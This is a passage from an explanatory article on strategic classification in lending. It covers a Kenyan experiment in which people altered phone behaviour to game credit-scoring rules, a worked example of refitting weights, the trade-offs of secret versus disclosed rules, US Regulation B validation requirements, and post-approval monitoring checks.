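For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalized outgoing texts. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

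The table below shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, averaged over all the targets. (It is the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid and what it should have paid.)

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to change behavior | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

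The standard rule looked slightly better on past data, so a developer comparing the two in the usual way would have chosen it. Once participants knew the formula, the standard rule's error was 12% higher than the other rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule raised its error by 11%, to a level 9.3% above that of the standard rule when kept secret.

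These averages may not apply to real lending. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, the sums were small, and each rule used at most three features. Some of the other targets were measures of phone activity, such as how many texts a participant had sent in an earlier week. Rules for those targets probably relied on texting, the easiest behavior to fake, so the average gain may be larger than a lender would see.

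A significance threshold would not have separated features that are easy to manipulate from those that are hard to manipulate. In a regression of income on ten phone behaviors, a 0.05 threshold would have kept outgoing calls, which had a p-value of about 0.00002, and excluded all five text counts. The text counts probably missed the threshold because they overlap with one another, not because texts are easy to fake. Average battery level was among the most predictive features in the study, and it was easy to manipulate.

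### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They treat it as a game in which an institution commits to a rule and people then respond at a cost. The best rule is the one that works best once people have responded, even if another fits past data better. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, including the quadratic costs above when the rule is linear.

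Lenders more often wait for a model to deteriorate and refit it to recent data. The worked example shows how this can go wrong. Measure repayment so that its variance is 1, and suppose the lender's original weight was β = 0.4. For β/c to have a variance of 3, 1/c must have a variance of 18.75. If the lender corrects for the average shift in behavior, its mean squared error at any weight β is:

1 − 0.8β + β²(1 + 18.75β²)

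| Weight on the feature | Error once applicants respond |
|---|---|
| 0 (feature ignored) | 1.00 |
| 0.40 (best fit to the original data) | 1.32 |
| 0.10 (first refit) | 0.93 |
| 0.34 (second refit) | 1.09 |
| 0.18 (best weight, allowing for the response) | 0.91 |

The original rule has an error of 0.84 before applicants change their behaviour. Afterwards, its error is higher than if the lender ignored the feature, even though the feature is still highly statistically significant. The first refit uses noisy data, so the lender cuts the feature's weight to 0.10. Applicants then have little reason to change their behaviour, the feature looks reliable again, and the second refit raises the weight to 0.34.

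In this example, the weight would slowly settle near 0.21 with further refits and perform almost as well as the best weight. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found the weights still swinging after 1,000 refits. Each new rule fitted the latest data well but failed when people responded to it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the refitted rule performed nearly as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then got worse.

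### Gaming and real improvement

The model assumes that changing the feature doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay. That is true of sending fewer texts, but some changes in behaviour do make an applicant a better risk. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for larger loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts. Someone who builds up savings over a year may be more likely to repay, but someone who borrows from a cousin the day before applying and returns the money the day after is not. The account balance on the day of the application would look the same in both cases.

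*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, gives the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn. It also cites a case of pure gaming. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to appear poorer.

If the whole relationship in the worked example were causal, so that each extra unit of x improved repayment as much as a naturally occurring unit does, the same response would *raise* the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.66. The original p-value would be the same in both cases, because it was calculated from data on people who were not responding to the rule.

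A lender can ignore causes as long as its applicants behave as they always have. Once they respond to its scoring rule, causes determine whether the rule improves their finances or only its own error rate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) argues formally that designing a rule that rewards real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

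### Secrecy and features that are hard to fake

Many lenders would say they can avoid this by keeping the rule secret, and the Kenyan results partly support that view. When participants knew only the target, the standard rule's error was 3% higher than in control weeks. People tried to look rich but didn't know how. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the formula. Even the manipulation-aware rule was less accurate when disclosed than the standard rule was when secret.

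But the experiment gave participants little chance to work out a secret rule. The researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced the same target with the formula hidden. Real applicants can apply repeatedly, compare notes and pay for advice, and the man with 30 SIM cards needed only a few months. A secret rule may then fail suddenly, after the lender has built a large business on it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a secret rule can make less accurate decisions than a published rule designed with gaming in mind, because applicants act on wrong guesses about the secret rule.

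Secrecy also hurts honest applicants, who can't find out what would improve their chances or spot an error in their records. The law limits secrecy too. EU data protection rules entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons, or tell them they can ask for those reasons, and each reason reveals part of the rule.

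The lender could also use only features that are hard to fake. It could then publish the rule, but it would lose information. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that dropping the most manipulable features sometimes made predictions worse, and in extreme cases left no features predictive enough to use. Giving an easily manipulated feature less weight can work better than dropping it.

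Features that are hard to fake can also be spurious. The share of time that a phone spent within half a kilometer of the Busara office was the most costly behavior in the study to change, per percentage point, but a lender in another city would learn nothing from it.

Lenders would also need to know which features are easy to change, and few could run an experiment like the one in Nairobi. A survey of 171 people, including researchers and online workers, offers a rough substitute. Their guesses about how Kenyans would respond had a correlation of 0.30 with the costs of changing behaviour measured in the experiment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight calculate in the 2026 online appendix to their paper that a disclosed income rule based on these guesses would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. The guesses made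 no difference for predicting intelligence.

### What US credit law asks for

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements it, sets a standard for credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* lists four conditions:

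1. The data compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The purpose of the system is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. The developer used accepted statistical principles to build and validate it.
4. The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

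The standard applies to the whole system. It does not set a significance threshold, require a test for each variable, or cover how many variables the developer tried before finding ones that passed.

Lenders don't need to meet the four conditions to use a scoring model. According to *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the conditions determine whether a system may use age as a predictive factor. Even a system that meets them can't count an elderly applicant's age as a negative factor.

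The fourth condition, revalidation, bears on gaming. The CFPB sets no schedule for it but says it must be frequent enough for the system to keep meeting professional statistical standards. Lenders must use their own data to revalidate. If they buy a system from a vendor, they must validate it on their own borrowers once they have enough of them. A system that fails no longer qualifies.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, left the four conditions unchanged and reissued the commentary on revalidation. It rewrote other parts of Regulation B and removed the "effects test", which had let people bring disparate-impact claims against lenders, as they can against employers. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

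The change still matters for spurious features. The old commentary included a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the effects test, and that the lender might then have to justify them. The new commentary omits this warning. Lenders still may not deliberately use neutral factors as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has held allows claims based on effects. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

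### Monitoring a rule after approval

Regulation B doesn't say how much predictive ability a system may lose before the lender has to adjust it. If a feature's correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the lender could report that the feature was still highly significant. The two checks the CFPB suggests would reveal much more.

One is to compare the delinquency rate in each score band. Suppose a score uses only the feature from the worked example, 10% of borrowers default, and the score and borrowers' underlying tendency to repay follow normal curves. The lender ranks each year's borrowers by score and divides them into fifths:

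| | Default rate at launch | Default rate after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 2% | 6% |
| Riskiest fifth | 22% | 15% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

The safest fifth still defaults less often than the riskiest, so the score would pass a test for any difference between them. But the safest fifth's default rate has more than doubled, and a lender that set its interest rates at launch would now be undercharging these borrowers.

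The other check, called population stability, compares recent applicants with the people in the validation data. It needs no repayment records, so it can give a warning before any loan goes bad. In the same example, even after the lender corrects for the average shift, about 34% of applicants would score in the range that used to contain the top fifth, and another 34% in the range that used to contain the bottom fifth.

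Neither check identifies the cause. A recession or a new advertising campaign could also change who applies and who repays, and a stricter cut-off can lower the correlation among approved borrowers even if nobody games the rule. Gaming is more likely if the features that are easiest to change have lost the most predictive power. The lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, which would show how well the rule works among the people it normally rejects.
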